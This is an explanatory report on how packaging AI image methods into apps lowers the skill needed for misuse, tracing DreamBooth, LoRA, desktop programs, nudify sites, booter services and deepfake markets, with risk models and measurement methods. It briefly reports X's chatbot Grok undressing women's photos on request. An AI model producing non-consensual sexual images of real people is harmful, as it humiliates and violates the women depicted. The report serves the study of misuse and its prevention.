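# How Consumer Packaging of AI Tools Lowers the Skill Needed for Misuse

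## From research code to one-click tool

Packaging means turning an AI model or research code into a product that hides installation, settings and hardware from the user. A new method for making pictures, imitating voices or writing software usually starts as a paper and some code that few people can run. Later, sometimes within months, people can use the same method by pressing a button in a phone app. The steps in between lower the skill threshold, the least technical ability a person needs to get a working result. The threshold falls for everybody, including people who want to make a fake nude of a classmate, imitate a stranger's voice or break into a company's computers.

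Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, distinguished three hazards. An "attention hazard" is research that draws attention to a harmful idea, such as cloning a voice for a scam. A "data hazard" is research that releases models, code or detailed instructions, which help wrongdoers who have some technical ability. A "product hazard" is software that anyone can use for harm as it stands, including people with minimal ability or a weak motive, who might do harm for fun but would not put much work into it. For example, researchers could make fairly good synthetic faces for well over a year before websites appeared that produced one for any visitor. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in live video, had by then existed for three years without anyone building an easy product on it, and Ovadya and Whittlestone thought harmful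 use "vastly less likely" for that reason. They based this judgement on examples, not usage counts.

A publicly released model can still be out of most people's reach. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish release from access in *Beyond Release*. Release determines whether people may have a model, while access depends on hardware and money (resourcing), the technical skill needed to use it (usability), and whether it suits the person's purpose, for instance by working in their language (utility). Packaging mainly affects resourcing and usability. Companies have a legitimate reason to package models, since most people who could use one don't want to learn how to install it, and a good interface lets a doctor or a shopkeeper do things that used to take a programmer. The same interface gives the same help to a malicious user with little technical skill, as Solaiman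 and colleagues point out.

### One picture, stage by stage

One harmless task is making a picture for a birthday card that shows a friend, who has agreed to it, as an astronaut on the Moon.

In August 2022 the way to do it was in a research paper. Text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written description called a prompt, could already draw an astronaut, though not this particular friend. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, showed how to teach a model one new subject from three to five photos. They paired each photo with a phrase such as "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare string of letters with almost no meaning to the model. Then they fine-tuned the model, which means training it further, until the string stood for that one dog. Training on so few photos tends to spoil the model's idea of dogs in general, so they added pictures of ordinary dogs, which the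 original model itself generated during the process. The training minimises a sum of two errors:

L = L_subject + λ · L_class

The first term is the error on the photos, the second is the error on the ordinary dogs, and λ (they used 1) sets how much the second counts.

The training took about five minutes on an NVIDIA A100, a processor made for data centres, but nearly all the work lay elsewhere. A reader with only the paper had to write the training program, find the processor and learn which settings worked. They also had to choose the right general word for the subject, such as "backpack". When Ruiz and colleagues used the right word, the similarity between generated and real pictures averaged 0.744. With a wrong one it fell to 0.454, and a backpack labelled "can" sometimes came out cylindrical. Training for too long produced pictures that repeated the poses in the original photos. All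 30 test subjects were objects or pets, so a reader who wanted pictures of a friend's face had to find out for themselves how well the method worked on people.

Within weeks, public code meant that users no longer had to program the method themselves, though anyone able to follow the instructions could probably program already. XavierXiao (2022), in *Dreambooth-Stable-Diffusion*, released an unofficial version for the image model Stable Diffusion on 6 September. According to the instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the user sets up a software environment by following another project's instructions, downloads Stable Diffusion, chooses which version of it to use, and generates the set of ordinary pictures (of men or women, for the birthday card). The user then starts training with a typed command and a configuration file. An update from three days after the launch, recorded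 in a copy at the software index Ecosyste.ms, recommends using 100 or 200 of the ordinary pictures, and finding some online if the generated men and women look too unrealistic.

All of this depended on Stable Diffusion having open weights, which meant that anyone could download its trained parameters, the numbers learned in training, and run the model on their own computer. The developer could not then see how people used it or take it back. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the research behind Stable Diffusion, had already reduced the computing power such a model needs by having it work on a compressed form of the image.

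Downloadable weights spare users from training a base model, which no hobbyist could afford, but users still need a computer that can run the model. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight language model from Meta, takes at least eight processors at roughly $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the servers. By contrast, a small version of an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek runs on a personal computer.

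Retraining a whole image model to add one friend is wasteful. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, does it with a small add-on file that teaches an existing model a new subject, such as one person's face. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the technique for language models. Training leaves the original table of weights W alone and learns two thin tables, A and B, and the model then runs with

W′ = W + AB

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, but an A of 1,000 by 4 and a B of 4 by 1,000 leave only 8,000 to learn. On the language model GPT-3, the technique cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. A hobbyist adapted it to Stable Diffusion, where it can run on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory, according to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*. Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware*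 (2025) reduced the memory needed to train a newer image model to under about 10 GB.

The files are also easy to share. By late 2023 people had made hundreds of thousands of them for language and image models, according to *S-LoRA* (2023), and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) lists the model-sharing sites Civitai and Hugging Face as public sources. Someone who downloads a ready-made file needs no photos and does no training. For the birthday card, this helps with a watercolour style or a film star's face, but nobody will have made a file of a friend who isn't famous. Once one guest has trained a file on the friend's face, though, the other guests can use it too.

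Desktop programs let people run this code by clicking buttons. The first description of *Stable Diffusion web UI*, a free program that opens in a browser window, dates from 22 August 2022. On 9 September, its feature list gained a one-click installer, with the remark "but you still must install python and git", which are programmers' tools. A week later, the list also included a tab with neural networks for repairing badly drawn faces. Fooocus, a later program, was simpler to use. The technology news site The Decoder described it as a free offline tool whose users can concentrate on the prompt and don't need to adjust values such as CFG (how strictly the picture follows the prompt). They still need a computer that can run the model.

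With a website or chat bot, the user no longer needs a suitable computer either. The user uploads a photo of the friend, types a sentence about the Moon and perhaps pays. The model is often hosted, meaning it runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can refuse requests and close accounts. Hosting can also lower the upfront cost. At the prices Solaiman and colleagues collected, the Llama model that takes $200,000 of processors to run privately cost $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input through an outside company. This stage also includes single-purpose apps such as nudify tools, which turn an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude or sexual image. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, contrast these tools, which need only one uploaded photo, with early face-swapping models, which took a lot of expertise. People who don't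 want to use an app can pay somebody else to make the picture, a trade that Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, list separately from models and software.

A company may still be able to switch off a chatbot that takes almost no skill to use, while a code repository that most people can't use may be beyond anyone's control. Ovadya and Whittlestone described an "access ratchet": once access to a technology has widened, nobody can generally narrow it again. This describes a file that thousands of people have copied much better than a hosted model, whose provider can monitor requests, limit them or block a user at any time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places hosted access nearer the closed end of its six-step scale than downloadable access. In mixed cases, such as a website that runs somebody else's open-weight model, the website's operator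 can refuse a request but the model's developer cannot.

In the last stage, the tool becomes a feature of a service people already use. *6 new things you can do with AI in Google Photos* (Marzan, 2025) gives the example of typing "Remove Riley's sunglasses" while looking at a snapshot. Google Photos then draws on other pictures of Riley, which it has already grouped by face. People who find prompts daunting can use templates, including one that puts the user in a winter holiday card. In earlier stages, users also had to get the finished picture to its audience themselves. A photo service has a share button, and a social network can let users make and publish a picture in a single step.

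| Stage | What the user still supplies for the card | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Programming, base model, data-centre processor, photos, judgement about settings | Inventing the method |
| Public code | Installation, base model, processor, photos, ordinary pictures, settings | Writing the training program |
| Open weights | Installation, processor, photos, ordinary pictures, settings | Training a base model |
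| Ready-made add-on file | Installation, consumer graphics card, prompt | Photos and training, if somebody has already made the file |
| Desktop program | Graphics card, add-on file or photos, prompt | The command line and most settings |
| Website or chat bot | Photo, prompt, account, sometimes a fee | Hardware and installation |
| Built-in function | A short request or a tap | Uploading the photo, and often sending the result elsewhere |

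Agents change this order because they can run research code before anyone has built a product from it. An agent is a model connected to software tools that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction. It can set up the environment, run the training command, read the error message and try again, which is most of what XavierXiao's users did by hand. In an undated interview published by the venture capital firm a16z, the investor Martin Casado imagined giving the model "a keyboard and a mouse" and telling it in English what to do. For a person with a capable agent, public code may already be about as easy to use as an app, provided the agent's maker allows the task.

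### Packaging, capability and price

When use of a tool jumps after a launch, packaging is only one possible cause. The model's capability, meaning what it can do at its best, has often risen at the same time, and the price has often fallen.

The training step disappeared because further research made the models more capable. DreamBooth had to fine-tune the model for every new face, and no interface could have made that instant. In *Subject-Diffusion*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a model that needs one reference image and no training for each new subject, and *PhotoMaker* (2023) describes a group of methods that do the job in a single pass through the network. A person who could not run DreamBooth's code could hardly run the code behind these papers, but an app built on them can work from one photo, where an older app would have needed several photos and a wait.

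ChatGPT is the usual example of packaging with little new capability. When OpenAI launched the chatbot on 30 November 2022, it already sold access to its language models through an API, a connection for programmers. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, told a16z that the two were "fundamentally the same technology", with perhaps a small difference in the training from human feedback. OpenAI's staff expected little from ChatGPT. "None of us were that enamored by it," Greg Brockman told Forbes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Simon Willison, a programmer, writes that a million people signed up in the first five days. The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT was free, while API customers paid. Feedback training also taught OpenAI's models to follow instructions, so even a small difference in that training may have mattered a lot to a beginner.

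Google came closer to changing one thing at a time, presumably without meaning to. In April 2026, it let its chatbot Gemini take pictures directly from a user's Google Photos library. People could already upload the same photos to the same image model by hand, so this was a change in packaging. It "essentially streamlines an existing workflow", according to Ars Technica's *Gemini can now create personalized AI images* (2026). At first, only paying subscribers in the United States got the feature (Quartz, 2026). On 29 June, Sharon (2026) announced in *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users* that all eligible users in the country could use it for free.

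## How easier tools can multiply misuse, and how to measure it

A free button in a photo app lets far more people make a convincing fake picture. How many of them go on to make a harmful one depends on other things besides ability. A simple model splits the number of acts of misuse in a year, M, into five factors:

M = N × a × w × k × s

N is the number of people with some motive for misuse, however faint. A share a of them can use the tool, and that share depends on the skill threshold. Of those who can, a share w are willing to make the effort. Each of these people makes k attempts a year, and each attempt succeeds with probability s.

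Packaging mostly raises a and w. It can raise s too, since an app leaves the user fewer settings to get wrong. In principle N stays the same, although an advert for a nudify tool could give the idea to people who had never thought of it.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose a million people in some country have felt like making a humiliating fake picture of somebody they know, and the same image method is available to them as research code, a desktop program or a website.

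| Invented numbers | Research code | Desktop program | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with some motive (N) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share able to use the tool (a) | 0.2% | 5% | 80% |
| Share of those willing at that effort (w) | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Attempts per person per year (k) | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Chance of success (s) | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Acts of misuse per year (M) | 200 | 7,500 | 128,000 |

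The number of people able to make the picture rises 400-fold, from 2,000 with the research code to 800,000 with the website, and the number who try rises from 40 to 80,000. Website users try only twice a year instead of ten times, but misuse still rises from 200 acts a year to 128,000, a 640-fold increase. Most of that increase comes from the greater number of people able to make the picture, but the lower effort also matters. If only 2% of the people able to use the website were willing to, as with the code, there would be 25,600 acts a year.

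This depends on most of the million having a weak motive. A hundred determined blackmailers would learn to run the code or pay somebody who could, so the website would save them a few weeks but lead to few additional acts of misuse.

Misuse may also hardly rise because another obstacle remains, but here the formula can mislead. Suppose only one attempt in a thousand gets past some later obstacle. Every total in the bottom row is then a thousand times smaller, but the website still causes 640 times as much misuse as the code. Packaging makes little difference only if the obstacle stops the newcomers in particular. For example, a telephone scam might require both a cloned voice and a bank account in a false name to receive the money. If 500 people in the country have such an account, and 300 of them can already clone a voice with research code, a website that lets everybody clone voices raises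 the number who can carry out the scam from 300 to at most 500. Multiplying averages would miss this limit, because the people who could already use the tool are also the most likely to succeed with it. Hands-on laboratory skill may be an obstacle of this kind in biology.

### Published risk models

Researchers have built more detailed models for particular dangers. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate the yearly economic damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They calculate the chance of success by dividing an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what hackers do, and assuming that the attacker must succeed at every step. A five-step attack with an 80% chance of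 success at each step would therefore succeed 33% of the time. If AI made one step certain to succeed, the overall chance would rise only to 41%.

They estimate each factor first without AI and then with an AI system of a given ability, as the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), also prescribes. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, and language models simulating experts produced estimates on a larger scale. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of the time raised the expected damage, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a guess about the number of attackers has no such limit. But most of the effect of packaging would be on the number of attackers, which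 the model doesn't divide into motive, ability and willingness.

Murray and colleagues' model also has no input for ease of use. They measure an AI system by its scores on two sets of hacking tasks and assume that attackers have full access to its capabilities, so a simple new app built on the same system would not change any of their estimates. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right.

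Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, pay more attention to effort. Their subject is a novice who tries to do large-scale harm with the help of a hosted AI assistant. In slightly changed notation, the expected damage per year is

R = A × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

A is the number of attempts per year, and D is the damage from a successful one. f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds. The integral averages that chance over all novices. A helpful assistant raises p(t), especially for short times. Safeguards lower it because novices have to spend time getting around them.

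This treats willingness more realistically than a single percentage does. Because A stays fixed, though, an easier tool in this model can make existing novices more successful but can't attract new ones. The model also counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. That threshold may suit an attack with a home-made pathogen, but it would exclude someone who makes a fake nude in two minutes and would never have spent two weeks on it.

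### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody can observe all five factors at once, so researchers have to piece them together from sources that each cover one or two.

Downloads, sign-ups and website visits are the easiest figures to find, but they are the least direct measures of harm. They give a rough idea of how many people have obtained a tool. The usual mistake is to count a general photo app's downloads as misuse, when most of its users may be retouching holiday pictures. Even when a tool is built for abuse, signing up doesn't mean using it. Karami, Park and McCoy (2016) studied the leaked database of Lizard Stresser, a website that sold attacks on other websites, in *Stress Testing the Booters*. Of its 12,935 registered users, 176 had paid. Visit counts also include automated programs. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) recorded visits to similar sites after police had seized them,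 in *Assessing the Aftermath*, and found that these programs made about 15% of the visits at first and 40–50% by the end.

Surveys can detect misuse that no company or police force has noticed, and they are almost the only way to learn how many people have a motive but haven't acted on it. But victims can report only what they know about, and a woman may never learn that a fake picture of her is circulating in a private chat. Perpetrators have reasons to lie. When the behaviour is rare, careless answers can also greatly inflate the estimate. If, to use invented numbers again, 0.5% of respondents have made such a picture and 1% of the others tick "yes" by mistake or as a joke, the survey would give a rate of about 1.5%, three times the true figure.

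Providers of hosted models sometimes publish the number of accounts they have banned for misuse. These figures show that some people tried to misuse the models, and the case descriptions can show how much skill they had. But a company that bans twice as many accounts this year may simply have installed a better detector. Running the new detector over last year's records, if the company still has them, would give a fairer comparison. The counts also leave out people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

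Crime reports measure harm more directly, since people usually go to the police only when they feel wronged. But the count can also rise because newspapers have covered the subject, a new law has made the act a crime, or the police have added a category to their form. It can stay low for years if victims expect the police to do nothing.

Randomised trials are the best way to measure uplift, which means how much better a person does a task with an AI tool than with the best alternative, usually the internet alone. Chance decides who gets the tool, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. In a mid-2025 trial run by the research group Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks on basic laboratory tasks with either language models or only the internet. The models did not significantly increase success across the three core tasks together, according to a researcher who helped run the trial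 and whose account was published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

A trial like this measures part of s. It can't show how many people would have tried on their own, because the organisers recruited the participants. It is also slow and expensive. This one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A weak result doesn't establish the limit of what the model can do. Four in ten participants never uploaded an image to it, for instance, and outside developers may need months to package a model into useful tools. Comparing AI with the internet also can't separate the effect of packaging from that of capability. To do that, the organisers would have to give one group research code and the other an app, both running the same model.

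Before-and-after comparisons use events that happen anyway, such as a product launch or a police raid. They cost little and cover real offenders, but they mix the event's effect with that of anything else that changed at the same time. After a launch, an analyst can easily mistake the effect of a stronger model for that of an easier tool. Seasonal changes can also distort the comparison. For example, a December raid comes just before the school holidays, when teenagers behave differently for reasons unrelated to the raid.

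### Synthetic control

A comparison group helps with this problem, but often there is no single good one. Synthetic control is a method that estimates an event's effect by comparing the affected case with a weighted mix of unaffected ones. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, give a short introduction to it. The analyst collects a "donor pool" of unaffected cases, for example other sections of the same web forum, and chooses weights v₁, v₂ and so on, none of them negative and all adding up to 1. The synthetic value in week t is

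C(t) = v₁Y₁(t) + v₂Y₂(t) + …

where Y₁(t) is the number of posts in the first donor section that week. The analyst picks the weights that make C follow the affected section as closely as possible before the event. Afterwards, the gap between the affected section and C is the estimated effect.

Suppose a section had 100 posts a week before a new law, while two donor sections had 60 and 160. Weighting the donors by 0.6 and 0.4 gives 36 + 64 = 100, which matches the affected section. After the law, the donors have 80 and 170 posts, so the synthetic value is 48 + 68 = 116. The affected section has 110, which is ten more than before the law but six fewer than the 116 expected without it. A real study has to match many weeks, because two weights can match a single week's count by luck.

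To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the analyst repeats the calculation for each donor as if the event had happened to it. The effect is convincing if the affected section departs from its synthetic version more sharply than any donor does from its own. This test is weak when there are few donors. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that posting on other sites rose after a large deepfake forum closed, but one of their comparisons had only ten cases, so its p-value could not fall below 1/10, however large the effect.

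The method also assumes that the event does not affect the donors. This assumption can fail because of displacement, in which users or operators move to another tool or service after one closes. If people leave the affected section and start posting in a donor section, the synthetic value rises as the real one falls, and the analyst counts the same people twice. No choice of weights can separate two events that affect the same section in the same week.

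### DDoS-for-hire, a precedent from before AI

Criminals were selling packaged technical attacks to unskilled customers long before generative AI. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services known as booters sell these attacks by subscription, with cheaper plans ranging from a few dollars to about $20 a month. The customer picks the type of attack from a menu and enters the victim's address. Many customers are young, and typical uses include knocking an opponent out of an online game and disrupting a school exam. Booters resemble nudify websites more than open-weight models, because the operator supplies the attack servers and customers lose the tool when the service closes.

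Police takedowns have reduced attacks for weeks rather than years. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, counted attacks per week from June 2016 to April 2019 using decoy machines that attackers mistook for useful relays. They fitted a curve with a steady trend and seasonal changes, then added a term for each period in which attacks fell well below it. After the FBI seized 15 booter domain names in December 2018, attacks fell by 32% for ten weeks (β = −0.393, where the change is e^β − 1). When the hacking site HackForums closed its booter market in 2016, attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks. Because the researchers looked for drops first and then matched them to events, these figures may somewhat overstate the effects. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) examined the December 2018 seizures using internet providers' traffic data and found less traffic going to the relays but no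 significant change in the attacks reaching victims. Collier and colleagues suspect that its observation period, October to January, was too short to account for seasonal changes. After police seized another 49 domains in December 2022, Vu and colleagues compared four sets of attack records and found that attacks fell by 20–40% for six weeks at most, part of which may have been the usual Christmas dip. Over half of the booters came back, typically within a day. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 had no clear effect. Visits to the booters that returned after the first wave stayed 80–90% below the old level even after attacks had recovered, so web traffic alone would have made the operation look like a lasting success.

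Payment was a chokepoint, a service that many misuse tools depend on and a few companies control. In 2014, Karami and colleagues followed 23 booters and reported their accounts to PayPal, which began to suspend them. The share able to take PayPal payments fell from 70–80% to between 10% and 30%, and seven booters shut down. Leaked records from one large booter, vDOS, show that it had earned over $597,000 in two years, according to *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy. Its revenue fell from over $42,000 in the month before PayPal acted against it to just over $20,000 in its last full month, and its attacks fell by 40%, as KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reported from the research. The first of those months was its best, so the comparison exaggerates the fall a little, and the records can't show whether the missing customers went to a rival. Still, only 11% of those who had paid through PayPal switched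 to Bitcoin, according to Collier and colleagues.

Buying Bitcoin takes much less effort than learning to carry out an attack, so the low figure suggests that many vDOS customers were only weakly motivated. They could still use the service, but fewer were willing to make the extra effort. Lizard Stresser, which accepted only Bitcoin, turned less than 2% of its registered users into paying customers, compared with 15% and 23% at two booters that accepted PayPal. Karami and colleagues caution that press coverage may have drawn many people to Lizard Stresser out of curiosity. Even so, 42 of its 225 support requests came from people asking to pay with PayPal.

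Willingness also seems to have fallen in Britain when the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared Britain with the United States, where the adverts did not appear. On an index that set attacks in both countries to 100 in June 2016, the slope of the British trend fell from 3.2 during 2017 to −0.1 while the adverts ran, and the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. The adverts ran for about six months, and Vu and colleagues note that the effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

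## Sexual deepfakes: from face-swapping code to undressing apps

Booters let customers buy attacks they could not have carried out themselves, and fake sexual images became a similar service. But anyone could also copy much of the software behind these images, so closing a service did not remove the tool. Synthetic intimate imagery means AI-made sexual images of a real person, produced or shared without consent. In 2017, making it took some technical skill, a powerful computer and many pictures of the victim, but by 2023 it took one photo and a web browser.

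### Face-swapping code

On 2 November 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" opened a forum of the same name, where members used machine-learning software to put the faces of famous women into pornographic videos. The code soon appeared on GitHub, and other programmers made it faster, better and easier to use. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), written for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that detected such videos, recounts this history.

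In mid-January 2018, forum members packaged the method as a desktop program called FakeApp, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies*. The Next Web (2018) wrote on 25 January that anyone who could install the program and supply training pictures could now use it. The forum had 15,000 members at the time. Reddit banned it on 7 February, and Ding and colleagues put its membership before the ban at over 90,000. FakeApp may not account for the growth, because newspapers were covering the forum in the same weeks and some new subscribers may only have wanted to watch.

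FakeApp was also harder to use than the coverage suggested. Dazed reported that it took eight to twelve hours to process one short clip, and VICE described the results in retrospect as mixed. A year and a half after FakeApp's release, Ajder and colleagues still considered many face-swapping programs unsuitable for amateurs, because they required a powerful graphics processor and some knowledge of programming. People who lacked these could pay individual creators about $30 for a custom video, or use automated services that charged as little as $2.99, although one service required 250 photos of the subject and took two days. After the Reddit ban, many members moved to MrDeepFakes. The site, which has since closed, became the most prominent market for sexual deepfakes, according to *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024).

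Needing so many pictures limited who could become a victim. Ajder and colleagues found 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, up from 7,964 in December 2018, and 96% were pornographic. On the five leading deepfake pornography sites, every subject was a woman and 99% worked in entertainment. These figures partly reflect what viewers wanted to see, and a video of an unknown woman might never have reached a public site. But an ex-boyfriend or classmate trying to make one would also have struggled to find 250 suitable photos of her.

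### DeepNude

With DeepNude, a desktop program released on 23 June 2019, users no longer had to collect a set of photos or train a model. The developers had already trained its neural network to turn a picture of a clothed woman into a picture of a naked one, so the user only had to supply one photo and wait 30 seconds. The program generated a fictitious body, which was always a woman's because the developers had trained it only on women's bodies. The free version put a large watermark across each picture, while the $50 version added only a small mark with the word "fake".

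Four days after the launch, the journalist Samantha Cole criticised the program in Motherboard, VICE's technology magazine. So many people then tried to download it that the website went down in less than 24 hours. According to the developers, the site had 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users in June, and Ajder and colleagues think that most of them came on that day. In Ovadya and Whittlestone's terms, the article was an attention hazard because it told people that the tool existed, and the tool was a product hazard because those who looked it up could use it immediately. The figures measure website traffic, so they don't establish how many people made a picture.

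The developers withdrew DeepNude, saying "the world is not ready" for it. By then, thousands of people could have had the program on their computers, and copies spread through code repositories and file-sharing networks. Two new websites offered what they called an improved version for $1 a photo or $20 a month. On 19 July the original developers put the software up for sale, and an anonymous buyer paid $30,000.

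The withdrawal may even have led to a simpler product, because customers of the new websites didn't have to install anything. The next year, a free bot on the messaging app Telegram did the same job inside a chat window. It had victimised tens of thousands of women by October 2020, according to a news report quoted in ASIS International's *Deepfake Bot Creates Pornographic Images of Thousands of Women*. That was almost two years before Stable Diffusion, so undressing apps predate the current generation of image models. The newer models made the apps' pictures more convincing and allowed many more operators to start one.

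### Downloadable models of real people

Stable Diffusion's open weights let users run the model without a provider's filters, and LoRA files let them add a particular person to it. According to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025), programs with graphical interfaces opened this kind of customisation to people without advanced technical skills. Users shared many of the resulting files on the model-sharing site Civitai, where about 15% of the add-on files imitated real people.

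The most detailed count comes from the Oxford Internet Institute. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected the records of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 models, dating from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024, which users had downloaded 14,908,183 times. Four in five were LoRA files. Wagner and Cetinic's 15% share implies a similar total, about 33,000 of the 221,304 add-on files they recorded.

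Hawkins and colleagues then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 versions of two model families, Stable Diffusion and the newer Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They identified about 2,080 that imitated real people, 96% of them women. The proportion was similar in the larger sample, where 97 of the hundred most downloaded models depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups. Most of the hundred depicted actresses or musicians, but people didn't have to be famous to be imitated. Over a thousand models were tagged for Instagram, and one of the women depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

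A model of an actress is not necessarily meant for making sexual pictures of her. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had the tag "nude". The "nude" count probably greatly understates intent, because Civitai's rules forbade sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had good reason to avoid explicit tags. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and nobody can see what people do with the models on their own computers. One person may download fifty models and never use them, or make thousands of pictures with one. The study is therefore a very good measure of how available the models are, but only a rough measure of how much they are used.

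It does show how far a few people's work can spread. Just 2,804 accounts had uploaded all the models, and downloads averaged over 5,000 per account. Half of the accounts had uploaded only one model, and a single account had uploaded 975. The uploaders earned little on the site itself, where tips for these models totaled about $1,500.

Making a file for a new person had also become much easier. In 2019, the service had required 250 photos and two days. Model descriptions and tutorials now mentioned as few as 20 images, about 15 minutes of training and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, which is at the upper end of what consumers buy. The 15 minutes come from an advertised tutorial, not a test with beginners, and exclude the time needed to install the software and learn to use it.

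Uploads jumped in August 2024, when the company Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of the Flux add-on files on Civitai that Hawkins and colleagues examined imitated real people. They attribute the jump to Flux, which made better pictures and was cheaper to customise. Because Flux brought both changes at once, the timing doesn't show how much of the jump came from the model being more capable and how much from it being easier to customise.

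### One photo and a free trial

All this still left out people who had no suitable computer or didn't want to learn about LoRA files. That changed in 2023, when anybody with an internet connection and one photo could target any woman, according to Indicator (2025), a publication that investigates online deception. *A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), a study for the network-analysis company Graphika, describes how making such images went from a custom job offered on obscure forums to an automated online business. Lakatos judges that the main cause was better and more accessible open image models, which let many more operators produce realistic pictures cheaply. Without these operators, customers would have had to host, maintain and run their own model.

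With Telegram bots, users don't even have to find a website. In September 2023, 52 Telegram groups used to access these services had at least a million users.

The first few pictures are usually free. ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that works on extremism and online harm, gives the typical price list:

| Offer | Price |
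|---|---|
| Trial | 1–5 free images |
| Single image | $0.10–$0.50 in credits |
| Bundle of credits | $9.99–$49.99 |
| Monthly subscription | $9.99–$19.99 |

Patane's later study for Graphika, *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, found that operators give the credits playful names, such as "gems" and "desires". A free trial matters more than a low price for somebody with a weak motive, because a teenager who would not enter card details for a cruel joke can still make one picture, which is enough to humiliate a classmate.

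ISD writes that competition has driven prices down significantly. This seems right for single images, since the sites selling DeepNude's successor charged $1 in 2019. Subscription prices have hardly changed in recent years. Fortune (2023) reported that some services charged $9.99 a month in 2023, and the cheapest subscriptions still cost about that much, but customers now get more for their money. Indicator found that by mid-2025 a growing number of services could turn one photo into a short explicit video. In 2018, FakeApp's users had needed a set of training pictures and a night of processing to make one.

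Age checks are rarely an obstacle. Of the 163 sites that ISD could apparently reach from the United Kingdom on 1 April 2026, two tried to verify that visitors were adults, 61 only had them click "yes", and the other 100 had no age check. In December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X did not need a separate website. They could reply to a woman's photo and ask X's chatbot, Grok, to undress her.

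### How large the market is

There are three counts of the websites, made over two and a half years. Lakatos made the first in 2023 and the second in 2025, reviewing 85 sites by hand with Indicator. The 2025 analysis found 18.5 million monthly visitors and about $36 million in yearly revenue. Thred, an online magazine, repeats these figures but mistakes the monthly visitors for a six-month total. ISD made the third count in March 2026.

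| Count | Period | Sites | Visitors per month | Average per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakatos, for Graphika | September 2023 | 34 | 24 million | 700,000 |
| Lakatos, with Indicator | 2025 | 85 | 18.5 million | 220,000 |
| ISD | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million | 250,000 |

(ISD had traffic data for 160 of its 181 sites, and the average refers to those.)

The three teams in the table probably counted different things. If their figures formed one growth curve, the market would have shrunk by almost a quarter in two years while the number of sites more than doubled, and its audience would then have doubled within months. Lakatos looked for services that sell undressing. ISD also included face-swapping, clothes-changing and general picture and video editing sites if they appeared to lack safeguards, and many visitors to an editing site may want something harmless. ISD's most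 popular site alone had over nine million visitors a month.

Ten of the leading nudify sites that Indicator tracks had a little over 10 million visits combined in October 2025, while ISD's top ten had 161 million from December to February, or about 54 million a month. Some of that gap may be real growth, since the Grok scandal in January drew enormous publicity. But a fivefold rise in so short a time is hard to believe, and ISD's wider definition probably explains most of the gap.

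The visitor numbers are also estimates by the web-analytics company Similarweb, and ISD treats them only as a guide to scale. The table may count someone who tries the free images on five sites as five visitors, but it leaves out Telegram bots, app-store downloads and any website that the researchers' searches missed.

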